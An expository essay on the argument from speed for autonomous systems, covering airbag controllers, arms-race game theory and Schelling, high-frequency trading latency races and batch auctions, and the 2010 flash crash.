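# Automation races and the argument from speed for autonomous systems

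## The argument from speed and the objection to it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once switched on, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. People defend such systems on the grounds that they may cost less than staff, make fewer mistakes, or go where nobody wants to go. Another common defence, the argument from speed, is that in some settings events move faster than a person can decide, so a system that had to wait for a person would act too late to do any good. This argument comes up in stock trading, the defence of ships against missiles, nuclear warning, computer security and, more recently, debates about general-purpose AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue open-ended tasks by choosing and taking many kinds of action.

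One objection specific to this argument is that the race to automate may have created the need for speed that is used to justify it. Competitors who automate against each other shorten the time each has to react. Each can then point to the reaction time, which really is short, as its reason for automating.

### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. A response to some event is of use only if it comes within a time T.
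2. A person who had to approve the response would need longer than T.
3. So a machine must respond without a person's approval.

T is the deadline. A system's latency is the delay between an event and the system's response to it, so the second line means that a human approver's latency exceeds the deadline.

The conclusion does not follow without two more premises. The first is that the machine's response, mistakes included, is better than doing nothing. A machine that meets the deadline but is wrong half the time may be worse than no response at all. The second is that no alternative, such as a thicker wall, a spare copy or an agreed pause, would deal with the event just as well. If one would, nobody has to hand over the decision. When T is very short, people tend to accept both premises without examining them.

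How much control the argument's conclusion gives the system depends on the role it leaves for a person. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, no one approves or monitors the system's actions, or can veto them. Keeping someone on the loop works as a compromise only if that person has time to use the veto. A supervisor who needs a minute to understand what the system is about to do cannot make an informed veto if the system acts within a second.

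Speed and the removal of human control are separate, though talk of "machine speed" tends to conflate them. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk on autonomous weapons in which Horowitz, a political scientist, treats the potential for faster operations and the potential for less human control as two characteristics, each with its own effects on stability. A better radar can speed up operations while leaving a person in control, and a slow system can run for weeks with nobody watching. The argument from speed links the two through its second premise.

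### Where the argument works: the airbag

In a frontal crash, an occupant without a seat belt keeps moving forward until he hits the inside of the car, so the airbag has to be full before then. Business Fleet, a trade magazine, puts the time from impact to full inflation at about 50 milliseconds for a crash into a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour. The decision to inflate the bag can take only part of that time, because the gas needs time to fill it.

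In *Preliminary Evaluation of Advanced Air Bag Field Performance Using Event Data Recorders*, Gabler, Thor and Hinch (2008) measured how long airbag controllers take to decide to fire. They read the crash recorders of 29 General Motors vehicles that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, had driven into barriers. On average, the controller fired the driver's airbag 7 milliseconds after its crash algorithm started, with a range of 2.5 to 17.5 milliseconds. Side airbags have even less time. They typically deploy within the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of a side crash, according to Mueller's *Airbags*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

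WardsAuto reports that the algorithm in Bosch's airbag controllers interprets sensor data in 10 milliseconds, ten times faster than a person can blink. A blink therefore takes about 100 milliseconds, twice the time from impact to a fully inflated airbag, so neither training nor a better dashboard could make a person fast enough to do the controller's job.

The premise about quality also holds, although the early record was worse than most drivers probably realise. NHTSA estimates, as Mueller reports, that frontal airbags saved 70,059 lives in the United States through 2019. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to the force of the inflating bag in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than nine in ten of those passengers were children and infants. The periods differ, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Regulators changed the rules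 so that carmakers could reduce the force, starting with 1998 models, and later required sensors that adjust the bag for a small adult or a child seat. JPL, the NASA laboratory, assessed the technology in the late 1990s and expected that unreliable components would still cause tens to hundreds of unintended deployments a year, with perhaps a few serious injuries.

Airbag controllers also take longer in real crashes. Across 132 crashes, Gabler and colleagues found a median firing time of 20 milliseconds, and a quarter of the bags took longer than 35. Twelve took 72.5 milliseconds or more. Many of those twelve crashes involved a narrow object, such as a pole, or a small change of speed. The researchers suggest that in some of the milder crashes the controller needed longer to tell whether the bag was necessary. So even an airbag controller must balance acting early against having good evidence.

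The seat belt is an excellent alternative to the airbag, and it needs no decision from anybody at the moment of the crash. By the NHTSA estimates that Mueller cites, a lap and shoulder belt alone cuts the risk of death in a frontal crash by 50 per cent, an airbag alone by 34 per cent, and the two together by 61 per cent. The case for automation therefore covers only the 11 percentage points that the airbag adds to the belt, which only something very fast can supply.

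The airbag is an example of protective automation, a narrow system that makes one fixed defensive response faster than a person could. No person is involved during the 50 milliseconds of the response, but engineers spent years beforehand working out when it should happen. A front airbag typically fires for an unbelted occupant when the crash is equivalent to hitting a rigid wall at 10 to 12 miles per hour, and for a belted one at about 16. The engineers could test these thresholds with dummies, count the injuries and revise them, and crashes did not adapt to the thresholds they chose.

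### Where the deadline comes from

A deadline is exogenous if it would stay the same even if every competitor slowed down. For example, a driver in a crash would reach the steering wheel in the same fraction of a second even if every carmaker stopped making its electronics faster. An endogenous deadline is one that competitors shorten by choosing to automate or speed up. Many real deadlines mix the two, because physics sets a minimum and competitors have shortened the deadline toward it.

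The objection to the argument from speed is that T, the time available to act, may be endogenous, meaning that automation itself may shorten it. One can raise this objection while accepting every premise. Suppose one firm or army automates and can now act in a second. Its rival needs a minute to get a human decision, and by then the opportunity has gone. The second premise, which was false for the rival before the first party automated, is now true, so the rival automates too. The first party then faces an opponent as fast as itself, and any human checks it had kept begin to look like a handicap. At each step the argument is sound for the party making it, but when that party acts on the conclusion, it makes the premises true for another party.

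The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer wrote *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”* (2016) just before a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, when this process had not yet properly started. They used the Pentagon's description of weapons that “can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator”. They excluded the automatic defences already mounted on ships and trailers because these repeat pre-programmed actions in fairly controlled surroundings. They said the argument “we need them because they have them” did not apply to the remaining weapons, since nobody had them at that time.

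The remark reflects the year in which it was made and depends on a narrow definition of the weapon, but its logic is more durable. The second and third countries to build a weapon can justify doing so by saying “They have them.” The first country cannot, because restraint puts no country at a disadvantage when none has the weapon.

The obvious reply is that a government can act because it expects its rivals to get a weapon, before they have it. Altmann and Sauer knew this. They asked who would tolerate a “killer robot gap”, and noted that Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, had called the delegation of lethal authority inevitable. That is why they argued for an international ban rather than restraint by one country. They thought a ban would also keep battle from accelerating past human understanding, as it might if opposing swarms of drones set each other off within seconds.

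The underlying pattern is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, and the other side responds in kind. This can happen even when neither side wants a fight. A country may speed up its defences only because it fears a surprise attack, but its neighbour cannot be sure whether it is afraid or preparing to attack.

### An illustration with two players

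The people who have to meet a deadline can create it through their own choices, as in the following example, which uses invented numbers.

Two rivals, A and B, each choose either Slow or Fast responses to the other's moves. Slow means a human approves each response, which takes 60 seconds. Fast means a machine responds by itself in 1 second. Each side must respond before the other's next move takes effect, so its deadline is the other side's response time. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

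| | B chooses Slow | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A chooses Fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is slow, A gets 3 by staying slow and 4 by going fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by staying slow and 1 by going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

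The deadline has changed along with the payoffs. When both sides were slow, each had 60 seconds, which was just enough for a human approver. Now each has 1 second, and a human would be 59 seconds late. An analyst who joins A's staff after the switch will measure the deadline, time the approval process, and advise A to keep its machine. She will be right, because if A alone put its human back, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Her advice would mislead A only if A took it to show that the race had to happen.

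The risk of accidents could lower the payoff for being the only fast side from 4 to 2. If a machine acting without approval has a one-in-four chance of a mishap that reduces its owner's payoff by 8, the expected loss is 2. The other payoffs stay the same, on the assumption that the 1 for mutual speed already allows for accidents.

| | B chooses Slow | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
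| **A chooses Fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is slow, A now does better by staying slow, 3 against 2. If B is fast, A still does better by going fast, 1 against 0. There are now two stable outcomes instead of one, because neither side gains by changing speed alone when both are slow or both are fast. This game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who will eat well if they all stay at their posts around the stag, but who may each leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others.

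The outcome depends on how much the players trust each other. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will stay slow. Staying slow is worth 3p to A, and going fast is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Staying slow is better for A when 3p is greater than 1 + p, that is, when p is above one half. With the original payoffs, going fast was worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. This is 1 more than staying slow whatever the value of p, so more trust would not have made staying slow the better choice.

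If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to stay slow, so the promise is worthless unless somebody can punish a breach. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break the promise as long as it expects the other to keep it, so reassurance could be enough. Reassurance about software is hard to give, though, because A can photograph B's airfields from orbit but cannot easily see whether a person at B still reads each request before approving it.

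If A faces a concrete wall instead of B, the table no longer needs columns for the other side's choices, because a wall makes no choices and has no payoffs. A only has to decide whether a fast response is worth the money and the errors it causes. A faster airbag does not make the car hit the wall sooner, so A can treat the deadline as given. In the game with B, the deadline results from both sides' choices, and treating it as given ignores B's reaction to A.

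### Schelling on the advantage of haste

The worry is much older than AI. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, set out its core in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Schelling, 1960) and developed it in a chapter of *Arms and Influence* on the dynamics of mutual alarm (Schelling, 1966).

The chapter draws on the mobilisations of 1914. Continental armies relied on reservists and railways, and the side that reached the frontier first expected a great advantage. Russia had one railway plan for mobilising against Austria alone and another for mobilising against Germany too, and it could not switch from the first to the second once the trains were running. Mobilising against Austria alone would leave Russia exposed to Germany, but mobilising against both would alarm Germany and might lead it to mobilise as well. This security dilemma was worse because the steps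 that prepared a country to meet an attack also prepared it to launch one, so its neighbours could not tell which it intended.

Schelling then imagines the same countries as islands, each separated from the enemy it fears most by a hundred miles of rough water. An invader would need days to load and sail his ships. A defender in doubt could wait, and his preparations would threaten nobody. Schelling concludes that the decisive value of speed is “not inherent in the logic of warfare”. It depends on geography and technology, which both happened to favour speed in 1914.

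Schelling argued that a technology which “puts a premium on haste in a crisis puts a premium on war itself”. In his account, people start wars by deciding to, and accidents and false alarms can prompt that decision but do not start wars by themselves. If striking an hour sooner brings no advantage and striking an hour later no penalty, a government that hears an alarm can wait for better evidence. If an hour is decisive, the government is under great pressure to act as though the alarm were true. Its enemy is under the same pressure, and each knows this about the other, which adds to the urgency on both sides.

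Schelling also had a remedy, which was to build retaliatory forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines or missiles in hardened silos. A country can also protect its forces by detecting an attack early and launching within minutes, but survivable forces remove the need to launch on a warning that may be false. Schelling thought they would let both sides wait, because the enemy would know that their owner could wait and would have less reason to fear a hasty strike. This approach costs money, and he pointed out that a country with weapons to spare can more easily adopt delaying mechanisms and double checks.

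In the two-player example, this raises the payoff for staying slow while the rival goes fast, which was 0. If A can absorb a fast move and still get 2, then in the version with accident risk A does better by staying slow whatever B does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if B is slow, and 2 rather than 1 if B is fast. A has lengthened its own deadline without B's agreement, which counts against the gloomier view that nobody can slow down until everybody does.

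Schelling's decision-makers stay in the loop and feel the pressure themselves, whereas the argument from speed would relieve them of the decision. He anticipated that suggestion, writing in the 1960 article that a fast warning system is no use if the person in charge is “too indecisive, or too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer”. The important words are “too wise”, since people are sometimes slow because they have noticed that the evidence is bad. Schelling also didn't think instability always does harm. In a passage that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reproduces, he allows that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful. But that benefit comes from the passengers, and it is much less clear that it survives when software makes the decisions.

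He was also less sure than later critics that anyone chose the haste. He describes both sides as trapped by an unstable technology, and he leaves open how much governments control how technology develops. Whether a deadline is endogenous therefore has to be established case by case, and the presence of a rival alone does not prove that it is.

### Three questions for any case

A test of a claim about speed has to establish whether the need for speed comes from the task itself, as with an airbag, or from competition with rivals, as in an arms race. Three questions are mostly enough to tell which it is.

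1. **Would the deadline remain if all competitors slowed down?** If it would, the deadline is exogenous and the objection fails, as it does for the airbag. If it would not, the short deadline may still bind each competitor today, but it is no longer a plain fact of nature that the rest of the argument can take for granted.

2. **Who is able to lengthen it?** Sometimes one competitor can do so alone, by making itself less vulnerable to a fast opponent. Sometimes only all of them together can, or an outside authority with power over them all. An actor that could lengthen the deadline and prefers not to is in a weaker position to plead necessity than one that has no such power.

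3. **Is there a way to meet it without autonomy?** A seat belt protects without deciding anything, and a force that can survive a first blow does not have to answer within minutes. If such a measure covers most of the danger, the argument from speed supports automation only for what is left over, and only for the particular response that has to be fast.

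## High-frequency trading and the race to be first

In high-frequency trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other securities, reacting to new prices within thousandths or millionths of a second. No person approves the individual trades, and firms have a good reason for this, since a rival's order would reach the exchange first if the program waited for approval. Such short deadlines are new, as people still handled most transactions in the 1990s. Much of the time pressure comes from the way exchanges queue orders.

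### How the queue works

Most exchanges keep a continuous limit order book for each security. A limit order gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, such as "buy 100 shares at $100.00 or less", and the book lists the limit orders that have not yet been filled. Traders can add or withdraw orders at any time during the trading day. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer in the book will pay and the lowest price a seller will accept. When an incoming order meets the price of one already in the book, the exchange matches the two. It fills orders with better prices first, and among orders at the same price, it fills the oldest first.

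The exchange's computer handles the messages about each security one at a time, in order of arrival. A trader whose message arrives a millionth of a second before a rival's can take everything on offer, just as with an hour's lead. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, trace this rule to human trading, which also gave priority by price and time. A computer applies it far more literally than people did. Even if a million messages about one share arrived at the same moment, the computer would still have to put them in order.

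### Sniping, step by step

A market maker keeps offers to buy and to sell in the order book, hoping to earn the spread from investors who want to trade immediately. Suppose a share of a stock index fund is worth $100.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.98 and to sell 1,000 at $100.02.

1. The price of the index future jumps in Chicago. Every firm that watches it can work out that the fund is now worth $100.12.
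2. The market maker's program sends a message cancelling its offer to sell at $100.02, which is now 10 cents too cheap.
3. At the same time, the programs of five rival firms send orders to buy at $100.02.
4. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If it is the cancellation, no trade takes place. If it is a rival's order, the rival gains 10 cents on each of 1,000 shares, or $100, and the market maker loses the same amount. The other four rivals get nothing.

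Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. All six firms had the same information. If they are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-six chance of cancelling in time, because it is racing the other five.

The market maker has to earn back its losses to snipers by trading with ordinary investors. Suppose five investors each trade 1,000 shares with it between one jump and the next, some buying and some selling. Each trade brings in 2 cents a share, so the market maker collects $100. Its expected loss to snipers is five-sixths of $100, which leaves it about $16.67. A sniper has one chance in six of winning $100, which is also worth about $16.67. The two roles pay equally well, so no firm has a reason to switch.

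In general, let *s* be the spread, *J* the size of the jump and *k* the number of investors who trade between jumps. The two roles pay equally well when

*k* × *s*/2 = *J* − *s*/2

The left side of the equation is what investors pay and the right side is what a successful sniper takes, both per share on offer. With five investors and a 12-cent jump, each side equals 10 cents. The number of firms cancels out and their reaction time doesn't appear in the equation, so the spread would be the same whether all six firms took a second or a microsecond to react.

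This is a simplified version of the model in Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, and it explains why they expect spending on speed never to end. A firm that gets slightly faster than the other five wins the whole $100 every time. The others must match it or drop out, and if they all match it, each firm is back to an expected $16.67, minus the cost of the new equipment. They would all have been better off if nobody had bought it, so this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the first two-player example. In the full model, firms spend the entire prize on speed, and investors pay for all of it through the spread. When someone invents a faster link, the firms face the same choice again over the same $100.

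### A shrinking window and a constant prize

Before turning to their model, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in a draft of the same paper, compared a future that trades in Chicago with a fund that trades in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They used the message-by-message data feeds that the exchanges sell to trading firms, timestamped to the millisecond, from 2005 to 2011.

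The two prices move almost identically over an hour or a minute, but in 2011 the median correlation between their returns was only 0.09 over 10 milliseconds and 0.007 over 1 millisecond. This is expected, because each security trades in its own order book and nothing makes both books change at the same instant. Whenever one price jumps, the other is briefly wrong, and the fastest trader can buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one. Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year for this one pair.

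The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout the seven years, although competition this intense would have reduced profits in most businesses. The number of opportunities rose and fell almost entirely with market volatility, since prices jump more often in a volatile market. The firms therefore became many times faster without reducing the profit available.

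For the argument from speed, this is unusually direct evidence of an endogenous deadline. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react could have caught the typical opportunity in 2005 but would have missed it in 2011. The event it was reacting to, a change in an index of 500 companies, had not become any more urgent.

### Counting the races in London

One pair of securities cannot show how much of the market consists of such races. Ordinary exchange data cannot show it either, because they record only what changed the order book and so omit snipers who arrive too late.

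Aquilina and colleagues got round this through Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, which used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for the 350 largest listed companies. The data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to failed orders and to cancellations that came too late. The exchange's network time-stamped each message at its outer edge, where messages leave the trader's control, so that point is the end of the race.

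The researchers counted an event as a race if at least two participants went after the same share at the same price and on the same side, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and they acted at practically the same time. The last condition was the hardest to define. They required the second message to come too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The fastest traders needed 29 microseconds (millionths of a second) to respond to news from the exchange, and the exchange typically took about 150 to process a message, so a second message that came within the sum of those times had to be an independent response to the same event. They capped the window at 500 microseconds.

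By this measure, the average share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average was 79 microseconds. The races in such a share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and about 22 per cent of the day's trading by value took place in that time. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. The same firms were also among the losers in most races, as one would expect if they were all close to the maximum possible speed and chance often decided who won. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the outer wall after the losing one but passed through the exchange's systems slightly faster.

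The average race was worth only about £2. The profits from races equalled roughly half a basis point (0.005 per cent) of the value of all trading outside races, so an investor who trades £10,000 of shares loses about 50 pence. But the estimated total was £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and, if other stock markets resemble London's, about $5 billion a year worldwide. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading would cost 17 per cent less in a market without such races.

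The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. It also measures the total prize, only part of which is waste. Some of the money pays for cables and engineers whose only use is to beat other firms' cables and engineers, and some is profit that merely changes hands. The count of races is more reliable because it is based on messages sent by the traders who lost them. Before this study, the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The study attributes about a fifth of the trading in Britain's largest companies to these races, which makes that claim much harder to defend.

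### What physics fixes

In 2010 Spread Networks completed a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. Older cables followed railway lines and went round mountains, but this one ran nearly straight. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. By 2013 microwave links had made the cable obsolete, and Budish and colleagues noted that the round trip was down to 8.5 milliseconds.

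The round-trip time for signals between Chicago and New York cannot fall much further. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so no round trip can take less than about 8. Physics sets this minimum, so competition between traders cannot lower it. If the price of a futures contract changes in Chicago, nobody in New York can respond for at least 4 milliseconds.

But travel time sets only the minimum response time, and the deadline depends on the competition. If the fastest rival needed a minute to trade against an outdated price, a market maker would have nearly a minute to correct it, so a person could do it. Market makers have to react in microseconds because snipers do, and snipers have to because they are racing both the market makers and each other.

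As signals approached the speed of light, firms began competing over whatever delay remained. They rented space beside the exchanges' computers and on nearby rooftops, and moved their trading programs from software into specialised hardware. Aquilina and colleagues describe a race that went from milliseconds to microseconds, and in places to billionths of a second, within a decade. Even if every firm had identical equipment and received the news at the same instant, one message would still be first in the queue and its sender would still collect the prize. This queueing rule, rather than physics, drives the race by making it valuable to be first, and an exchange can change it.

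### Auctions ten times a second

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange divides the trading day into short intervals, such as a tenth of a second. During each interval, it collects orders without showing them to other traders, and anyone can still withdraw an order. At the end, it executes all the trades in that batch at the single price where supply meets demand. The exchange treats orders from the same interval as simultaneous, so it doesn't matter which came first.

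This has two effects on sniping. First, a small lead in speed rarely helps. Suppose the fastest sniper is 1 millisecond quicker than the market maker, and the interval lasts 100 milliseconds. If the future's price jumps halfway through the interval, both have plenty of time to react, and the market maker cancels its old offer. The sniper's lead matters only if the jump comes in the last millisecond or so, when the sniper can still submit an order but the market maker can no longer cancel its offer. That happens in about one in a hundred jumps. In general, a lead of δ in an interval of length τ keeps only δ/τ of the value it had in a continuous market.

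The other effect protects the market maker even when the jump comes too late. Its old offer to sell 1,000 shares at $100.02 goes into the auction along with orders from five snipers, who all know that the shares are worth $100.12. A sniper who bids $100.02 will lose to one who bids $100.05, and so on until the bids reach about $100.12. Since everyone trades at the auction's single price, the market maker sells at $100.12 and loses nothing. The snipers still compete for the shares, but they can win only by bidding more, which removes their profit.

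Batch auctions would end the race without putting people back in charge of each trade. The 2013 draft proposed one auction a second, or 23,400 a day for every security, and expected trading programs to keep doing most of the work. It also discussed older proposals for about three auctions a day, which would leave ample time for human deliberation, but raised concerns about unintended consequences, for example in derivatives markets. The need to match a rival's microseconds therefore comes largely from the market's design, while the case for using programs can rest on other grounds, such as the cost of having people watch thousands of prices.

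Batching might also lead firms to build more checks into their trading programs. In a continuous market, every check before an order is sent takes time, so a firm that leaves one out gains a small lead. Budish, Cramton and Shim told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets, that batching removes the incentive to give up robust code for speed. They also expected deeper markets that would be less prone to small flash crashes. They acknowledged in the draft that these claims about stability are less rigorous than the rest of their case, because the formal model does not cover them. But the point about checks bears directly on the safety of automated systems, because a race over microseconds removes the human check and then gives firms a reason to cut the automated ones too.

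### The case for fast trading

Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and more liquid (summarised in Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). In a liquid market, investors can trade quickly without moving the price much. There is good evidence that electronic trading as a whole has had these effects, and Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the move from human to electronic markets clearly and measurably reduced the cost of trading.

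Most of those reductions, however, seem to date from between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The typical opportunity in the New York and Chicago data still lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005, so the race had yet to reach its later speeds when much of the benefit arrived. Those later speeds may also have brought some benefit, but it is hard to credit them with the whole improvement. Budish and colleagues claim only that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than in the days of human traders.

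Faster trading also brings related prices into line sooner. In 2005, price changes in the fund and the future had to be measured over about 2.6 seconds for their correlation to reach 0.5. By 2011, 0.14 seconds was enough. Someone who trades a second or so after one of the prices moves therefore got a more accurate price in 2011 than in 2005. Few others seem to gain much, since investors rarely learn anything new about the 500 companies from one second to the next.

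A more practical defence is that the harm is small and reform might do more harm. Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary households need not worry about half a basis point. A British government report of 2012 dismissed frequent batching as "unrealistic and draconian", though without much explanation, according to the 2013 draft. Budish co-wrote all the main studies behind the case for reform and is one of its leading advocates, so independent evidence would be welcome. The 17 per cent saving is also calculated for a market without races, and traders might respond to new rules in ways the calculation leaves out.

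### Why exchanges keep the queue

A trading firm cannot lengthen the deadline by itself. If a market maker slows down, it gets sniped more often and must either quote worse prices or stop quoting. The exchange can lengthen the deadline because it writes the rule. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) ask why exchanges have not changed the rule, and part of the answer is that exchanges sell faster access to trading firms.

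An exchange charges traders for placing their computers next to its own, a service called co-location, and for fast data feeds. It has a monopoly on both, because a computer next to Nasdaq's doesn't help in a race at the New York Stock Exchange. Budish, Lee and Shim estimated that the three main US exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from selling speed in 2015, and thought the figure had reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022. Trading fees brought in several times less. They averaged a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade, because an exchange that charged more would lose business. US rules allow any share to trade on any exchange and require exchanges to respect better prices elsewhere.

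Greed alone would not explain why every exchange holds back, since a small exchange with little income from speed could try to take customers from the rest by running batch auctions. In the model it would succeed, because market makers with no snipers to fear could offer narrower spreads. Investors would then move to that exchange, and the difficulty arises after they do.

| Exchanges using batch auctions | Profit of a batch exchange | Profit of a continuous exchange |
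|---|---|---|
| None | – | Income from selling speed |
| One | High, from trading fees | None |
| Two or more | None, as fees fall to zero | None |

An exchange that switches alone earns a great deal until others copy it. Competition then drives fees back to zero, and the income from speed is gone too. If the exchanges faced this decision only once, each would still do better to switch, and all would end up with nothing. But they compete every day for years, and each can see that rivals would copy a switch. They all stay put as long as the profits from a short lead are worth less than the income from selling speed for ever. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, one year's profit is worth only about a twentieth as much as the same profit received every year for ever, so an exchange that expected rivals to copy it within a year would have to earn about 20 times its present speed income in that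 year to make switching worthwhile.

The traders and the exchanges are thus each in a prisoner's dilemma. The traders would end the race if they could agree to hold back, but the exchanges prolong it when they hold back from adopting the reform. Investors bear the cost of the race but have little reason to organise, since each of them loses so little.

A regulator with authority over all exchanges could require batch auctions, but Budish, Lee and Shim think a smaller intervention might be enough. The regulator could forbid imitation for a while, much as drug regulators grant some new medicines a period of exclusivity. Their rough calculation suggests that one or two years could suffice. It could also make approval cheaper and more predictable. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, blames approval more than income from speed. In its view, the main cost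 of introducing batch auctions would be getting permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and once one exchange had paid that cost, the others could use the approval for free. The two explanations are compatible, because the model predicts that an expensive first step followed by cheap imitation discourages innovators.

### Speed bumps and other attempts at reform

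Exchanges have shown more interest in the speed bump, a short delay they add to incoming messages. A delay that is the same for every message does not change who is first, so it cannot by itself stop a race between a cancellation and a sniper's order. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade against a quote but not cancellations. In the earlier example, the market maker's cancellation would reach the book before the five snipers' orders if the delay was longer than the snipers' lead.

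The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed an asymmetric speed bump in 2017. It was a small exchange with little speed income to lose, so under the model it was a likely reformer. Budish, Lee and Shim describe its proposal as the only one from an exchange that would have dealt with latency arbitrage comprehensively. Larger exchanges opposed it. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

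The Investors Exchange, or IEX, got further. It was a newcomer with no income from selling speed to protect, and it had raised more than $100 million by the time the SEC approved it as an exchange in June 2016. Its design, like those of the other small exchanges that have tried something similar, addresses only some kinds of latency arbitrage. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that such exchanges may benefit from staying small enough not to provoke the large ones. In 2019 the London Metal Exchange, ICE Futures and a Cboe exchange all proposed speed bumps, so the idea has spread beyond shares.

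Batch auctions have had less success in the form their advocates want, although stock exchanges already open and close the trading day with an auction. In October 2019 the SEC invited proposals for new ways of trading shares that rarely change hands, and named batch auctions as one possibility. It also said it was willing to let an exchange that tried them keep the trading in such shares to itself for a time, the kind of protection from imitators that the model calls for. But in 2024 Budish, Lee and Shim wrote that the large established exchanges had still not embraced the reform.

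## The 2010 flash crash and the fear of a flash war

The race for trading speed costs investors little on an ordinary day. A bigger worry is that fast automated systems may react to each other in ways none of their owners intended. The best-known example is the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. The term "flash crash" comes from this event and means a very fast fall and recovery of market prices in which automated trading plays a large part. Writers on military AI have since used the 2010 crash as the model for a flash war, a feared conflict in which opposing automated systems escalate before people can intervene.

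### The afternoon of 6 May

The crash centred on the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The main official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC. The most detailed academic report is *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had the exchange's record of every E-mini trade and the trading accounts on both sides of it. The two reports are not independent, because the regulators relied in part on an early version of the academic paper.

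The main events, in New York time, were these.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is down 1.5 per cent on the day |
| 2:32 | A fund manager's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | The Dow is down 3.9 per cent |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The CME's computer pauses trading in the E-mini |
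| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.2 per cent on the day |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the plunge |

The seller, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, wanted to protect its shares against a fall. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When the same trader had earlier used methods that also took account of price and time, it needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, according to the regulators' report as quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). This time the sale took about 20 minutes. Neither account mentions a rival or a rule that required the seller to go so much faster.

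At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and others were arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure from Chicago to the stock market. High-frequency traders bought too, but they rarely hold many contracts for long, so they soon began selling them on, often to each other. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the last 14 seconds before the pause, fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Prices fell another 1.7 per cent, and the value of waiting orders to buy had fallen to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day.

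The selling program did not distinguish this kind of volume from real demand. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. Kyle's lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014), describe this loop, in which the fast traders' volume speeds up the sale.

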